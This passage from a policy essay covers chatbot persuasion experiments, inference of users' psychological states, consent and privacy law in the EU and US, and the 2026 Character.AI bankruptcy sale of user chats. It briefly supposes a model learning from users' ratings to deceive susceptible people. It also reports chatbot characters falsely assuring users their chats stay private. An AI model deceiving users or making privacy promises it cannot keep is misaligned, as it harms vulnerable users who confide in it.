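But scale also multiplies the effect of messages that aren't personalised. In the political experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion about five times as much as personal data did. A large audience is a good reason to worry about AI persuasion in general, but it doesn't make profiles more important relative to other methods.

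A better reason to worry about small averages is that they can hide large effects on a few people. An average of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by about that much, or that 2% of people moved by 21.5 points and the rest not at all. If those 2% were also the least able to resist, the harm would be serious. Hackenburg and colleagues' average doesn't rule out such an uneven effect, but it isn't evidence for one.

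Another reply to the sceptics is that a chatbot can ask questions and adjust to the answers. Asking questions can help it learn more about a person, as it did for GPT-4 when Peters and colleagues had it ask questions that would reveal people's personalities.

Yet learning about people doesn't automatically make a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to draw out the participant's views before arguing, and others to appeal to the participant's moral values. Both did worse than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Automatic adjustment worked better. In one experiment, a second model read the conversation so far and chose, from at least 12 candidate replies, the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.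 The method doesn't need anything a psychologist would recognise as a profile, so a rule against storing personality scores wouldn't prevent it.

The most convincing reply is that users often disclose what a provider would otherwise have to infer. If an assistant has saved a user's remark about feeling lonely, its provider doesn't need to predict loneliness. Inference is inaccurate for felt support and attachment, where reported correlations are low, but this protects only people who keep their feelings to themselves, and those who confide in an assistant may be easier to exploit.

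This argument applies to anyone who can read the chats or act on them, including the provider, an operator and anyone who steals the chats. It doesn't apply to an outsider with only public posts, or to an advertiser who sees only how many people clicked. The argument is also unproven in one respect. Knowing that someone is lonely may help to sell them a companion app, but none of these experiments measured whether, or how much, it does.

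Researchers could test part of this without putting vulnerable people at risk. They could create pairs of accounts, have one account in each pair mention loneliness in an early chat, and later ask for the same ordinary help from both, such as holiday ideas. If the accounts were otherwise alike, a consistent difference in the ads or advice they received would show that the disclosure had affected later chats. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in how often a certain kind of ad appeared, researchers would need about 700 later chats in each group.

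## Consent and the law on inferred psychological data

Companies usually get permission to use people's messages by having them accept a privacy policy before they type anything. This works tolerably well for an email address, because people know what they are handing over, but badly for psychological inferences. The law in Europe and the United States only partly corrects this.

### What users can agree to

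The user who wanted to sound less needy knows they told the assistant about a boyfriend and bad sleep. They may not realise that keeping the TV on at dinner suggests loneliness, and if they don't, they can't decide whether to reveal that they're lonely. In *Beyond PII* (2025), Synthia Wang and colleagues asked 240 Americans to judge what an AI system could infer about people from short texts. The participants did little better than chance, and when they rewrote the texts to block an inference, they succeeded only 28% of the time.

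A provider can run a new model over old chats to infer users' psychological states, so someone who accepted a policy in 2023 may have agreed to let systems that did not exist yet analyze their messages. The purpose of the analysis can also change, for example if the provider starts selling advertisements.

Messages also contain information about other people. The user told the assistant that the boyfriend hadn't replied since lunch, but he never agreed to share that. Other people had written most of the messages in the teenagers' archives that Ding and colleagues studied. It is hard to see how a user who consents to an analysis of their own words could also consent for their friends.

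### What users expect

Most research on chatbot privacy covers what people share, not what a system infers from it. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues surveyed 422 people for *'AI is from the devil.' Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing* (2025). Chatbot users rarely shared passwords or identifying details, but often shared information about their health, lifestyle, finances and opinions. They worried less about privacy than non-users did, although half said they would stop using chatbots for privacy reasons such as a leak. Withholding a name gives little protection from a provider that already has the user's account details.

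The survey questions were about sharing, so the answers don't show that users accept psychological inference. The closest evidence is from the small test of TalkTuner, in which people wanted to see the chatbot's assumptions about them, but some were uncomfortable when they saw them.

People may also reveal more in a chat than they planned to. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations that people had shared through public links, and found that 8% contained private information that posed a risk. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter, compared with the 25% expected if people disclosed at a steady rate. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users gradually lose sight of privacy. Alternatively, people may start with a general question and add personal details when the answer doesn't fit their situation. In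 either case, they agreed to the privacy policy before they decided what to disclose.

Mollaeefar and colleagues leave religion, political opinions and sexual orientation out of their study's list of private information, explaining that people rarely state these directly and that judging whether a chat implies them is too subjective. Users who are asked to consent to such inferences also have difficulty judging what their chats imply.

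### Personal data and sensitive data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "personal data", which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. A loneliness score attached to someone's account is therefore personal data, even though the user never supplied it.

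Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data about health, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. Companies may process such data only if an exception applies, usually explicit consent. Health includes mental health, so a saved diagnosis of depression clearly qualifies.

It was less clear whether Article 9 also covered facts that could only be inferred from other data. In 2022 the Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this in case C-184/20, which concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. Heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of the details online, including information about their partners. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The law firm Matheson reports in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* that the court held that Article 9 covers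 data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information concerning a natural person".

According to the law firm Wiggin, the court rejected a narrower reading in which indirect clues would count for religion or politics but not for health or sexual orientation, because it would treat some kinds of sensitive data differently from others. The argument for that reading was that the article refers to data "revealing" religion or politics but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The court's decision matters for depression because depression falls under health.

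The ruling leaves open how weak a clue can be and still count as sensitive data. Almost any text reveals something about its author's mental health, if only through the correlation of .10 between pronoun use and depression. If that were enough, every email provider would need explicit consent to store a message. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of 2024, the court held that an order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even though the customer may be buying it for someone else. A certain degree of probability was enough, but the court didn't specify how much.

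A company that deliberately labels users as depressed is almost certainly processing health data. It is less clear whether a company that only stores their chats is doing so. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under Article 9 of the GDPR. Many people's chat histories probably contain at least one such item.

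Loneliness and attachment anxiety are harder to classify. Neither is an illness, so a provider could argue that "User feels lonely" describes the user's social life and not their health. The user might reply that loneliness often accompanies depression, so the entry indirectly reveals something about their health.

### When the inference is wrong

In the Meta case, the court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. This is sensible, because an employer who believes a report of depression can do as much harm if the report is false as if it is true. Under this rule, a crisis detector creates health data about everyone it flags, including people it flags by mistake.

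People can have inaccurate personal data corrected under Article 16, but it isn't obvious how this applies to inferred scores. If a model gives a depression score of 0.7 to a user who isn't depressed, the record of that score is still accurate. A company that stores only scores could argue that there is nothing to correct, even if it treats the user as depressed.

Article 9 has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This usually doesn't cover crisis detection, because most suicidal adults typing to a chatbot are able to consent. Unless a specific law permits the detection, the provider would probably need explicit consent, which people hiding their distress have the most reason to refuse.

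In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft that leaked beforehand would have limited Article 9's extra protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have excluded most psychological inferences. The Commission dropped that limit from the published proposal but kept a new exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system's training data despite efforts to remove them. The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree to the proposal and could change it.

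### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and these bans have applied since February 2025. Two of them concern influence.

The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that persuades a depressed user to stop treatment might meet that standard, but a personality-matched ad for a trip to Rome would be very unlikely to.

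The ban applies to a system's effects as well as its objectives. If a model learned from susceptible users' thumbs-up ratings to deceive them, its provider couldn't defend itself just by showing that it never intended this. But the provider could still argue that the model did nothing "purposefully" manipulative.

The second ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Long-lasting depression may count as a disability. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, loneliness generally isn't covered because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it may still fall under the ban on manipulation. A regulator would then have to prove that the company used a manipulative or deceptive technique, which is harder than showing that it took advantage of lonely people.

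The Act separately bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it using this definition. Under its guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotions from how someone types, because keystroke patterns are biometric data, but not from what they write.

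The EU AI Act bars an employer from using typing rhythm to detect that a worker is miserable, but not from having a language model read the worker's messages for the same purpose. The Act's duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them also covers only systems that use biometric data. The GDPR still applies to the messages. Treating biometric data and text differently makes little sense as a way to keep people's feelings private, since words can reveal feelings at least as clearly as keystrokes can.

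### American laws that cover inferences

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but some states regulate inferences explicitly. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most businesses since March 2024, protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for example by machine learning, and the Act's definition of "collect" includes inferring.

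A business needs consent to collect such data unless it needs them to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. An assistant can therefore use a remark about depression to answer the user's question, but its provider would need consent to calculate a depression score for advertising. To sell the data, a business needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year. People can sue companies that break the law.

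California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer's characteristics, including "psychological trends." This definition covers loneliness and attachment style more clearly than Washington's does, because it doesn't depend on whether they are health matters. Californians can ask to see and delete their data.

### A duty to detect and a duty to collect less

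Other state laws require companies to look for signs of distress. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to crisis services. California has required a similar protocol from operators of companion chatbots since January 2026. From July 2027, California operators must also report their number of crisis referrals each year, without information that identifies users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that further chatbot safety laws take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut on 1 January 2027.

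Congress could override some of these laws. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act, a federal bill that would broadly replace state rules on chatbots, according to the California Attorney General's *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026).

By contrast, the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and California requires collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU said that a measure isn't necessary if a less intrusive one would work just as well. It found that publishing the names of partners and relatives seemed to go too far when a general reference to "a partner" would do. By the same reasoning, a crisis detector may need to detect that a user is afraid of someone at home, but not to store that person's name.

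The conflict is limited because the New York and California laws cover what users *express*. A chatbot can respond to "I want to die" without a psychological profile or any record of earlier chats. To recognise the danger in a request to rehome a dog, it would have to remember earlier chats, which neither law clearly requires.

New York's law defines an AI companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions, so a chatbot that retains nothing might not be covered. The law may therefore encourage companies not to retain users' information, which would protect users' privacy but leave some of them without the required crisis protocol.

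### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to artificial characters, some of which present themselves as therapists. When its owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, the platform had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) notes that the platform stored users' conversations about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles.

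Users had reason to think these conversations were private. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, found that a user who asked whether chats would be shared got the answer "Not without your explicit permission". In a test by consumer groups, a therapist character promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

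Character.AI's privacy policy, however, allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold. American bankruptcy law gives customers' data special protection if the policy in force when a company files for bankruptcy prohibits such transfers. Character.AI had updated its policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for a record of the earlier versions and of how the company had told users about the changes. On 18 November the Trustee appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise the court.

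By then Character.AI had signed a contract to sell the platform to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for $10 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract called for a court order transferring users' chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks expired at closing, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy after that.

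Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a planned sale of Character.AI's assets, including users' private chats. The platform had more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The Oregon Department of Justice warned in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) that the buyer wouldn't have to honour requests to delete data.

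Bot Mutiny, citing California's press release, reports that the data also included risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The release, as reported, doesn't explain what the scores measured. If they measured suicide risk, a system meant to protect users had produced a list of the most vulnerable ones that was now for sale. Character.AI may also have flagged many of them by mistake.

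Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the new owner was committed to high privacy standards. It also said that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s would be transferred. A court hearing on the sale was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

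Keeping the service running is a reasonable purpose, and many users would probably be upset to lose their characters. But a new owner's good intentions do little to protect users unless the court order makes them binding, and the November contract called for an order that imposed only obligations the buyer had accepted. Excluding minors is a real concession to the states, though it may not protect minors who gave a false age. Character.AI might have to infer users' ages from their chats to find them.

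Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that companies should at least have to get users to opt in before selling their data. Saubestre also expected the old privacy policy to bind a new owner until users agreed to a change. The attorneys general, who had seen the contract, concluded that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the policy. If specialists can disagree about whether the policy would still apply, few users can have understood what they were accepting.

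Washington's health-data law might not have helped much. It requires signed authorisation for a sale of data, but a transfer as part of a bankruptcy doesn't count as a sale if it otherwise complies with the Act.

Even deleting chats might not undo their use. Character.AI trained its models on users' interactions, and Jones notes that models can retain personal information from their training data. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on them. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models, including a 2022 order over children's data collected by a weight-loss company. The exclusion would stop a buyer from profiting from improperly collected data, but it could also shut down the service if it covered Character.AI's main models.

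### What each remedy costs

Character.AI's bankruptcy is a useful test of other remedies, because it shows what remains when a company's promises no longer hold.

| Remedy | What a buyer would still get | Effect on detecting a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles that users can see and edit | Chats, and any inferences users hadn't deleted | Users may delete accurate warnings |
| Separate permission for psychological inference | Chats, and inferences about users who agreed | Misses people who refuse |
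| Limits on purpose and storage | Recent chats | Loses older context |
| Detection that leaves no record | Chats, but no risk scores | Loses patterns across conversations |

A visible profile lets users correct mistakes, such as an old entry about loneliness that no longer applies. Of the memories Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved nearly all without an apparent request, so users need some way to find them. But anyone who picks up the user's phone, including a controlling partner, can also read the profile. And if a company had to display every inference, it would have to store guesses that would otherwise disappear when the chat ended.

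A requirement for separate permission can't cover every inference, because an assistant can't give sensible advice about an unanswered text without inferring that the user is worried. It could instead cover labelling users, saving the labels, and using them for anything beyond the current reply. Such a requirement would mainly reduce revenue in advertising, but in crisis detection it would lead to missed cases. If only 40% of people in crisis gave permission, even a detector with a sensitivity of .90 would find only 36% of them. A provider could miss fewer cases by responding to explicit statements of crisis from all users and asking permission only to look for subtler signs, although European providers may need consent for both.

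Limits on the purposes for which companies can use data would stop a company from using a chat about grief to choose an ad. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice held that Meta couldn't target ads using all the personal data it had, without limits on time or type of data. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps to such limits, so enforcing them requires audits.

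Storage limits are easier to verify and still work if the company is sold. If Character.AI had deleted chats after 30 days, a buyer would have received at most a month of each person's messages. But people use companion chatbots partly because their characters remember them. Deletion would also prevent a system from comparing someone's writing over several months. A company could let users keep their histories on their own devices, but users could lose those histories if their phones broke.

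A detector that leaves no record would read a message, trigger a response and discard the score. The provider could still count the responses, and California's annual report requires only that total. With such a detector, there would have been no risk scores to sell. But the provider would struggle to measure the detector's errors. It could study a sample of conversations from users who consent, but they may differ from users who don't. Anyone reviewing a case before a relative is alerted would also need a record, at least until they had made a decision.

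Providers could compromise by keeping flags for a short time, separately from the profile and the advertising system. A flag that expired after a week would help an assistant understand a user who wrote on Monday about being a burden and asked on Friday about rehoming the dog, but not one who waited a month between the two messages.
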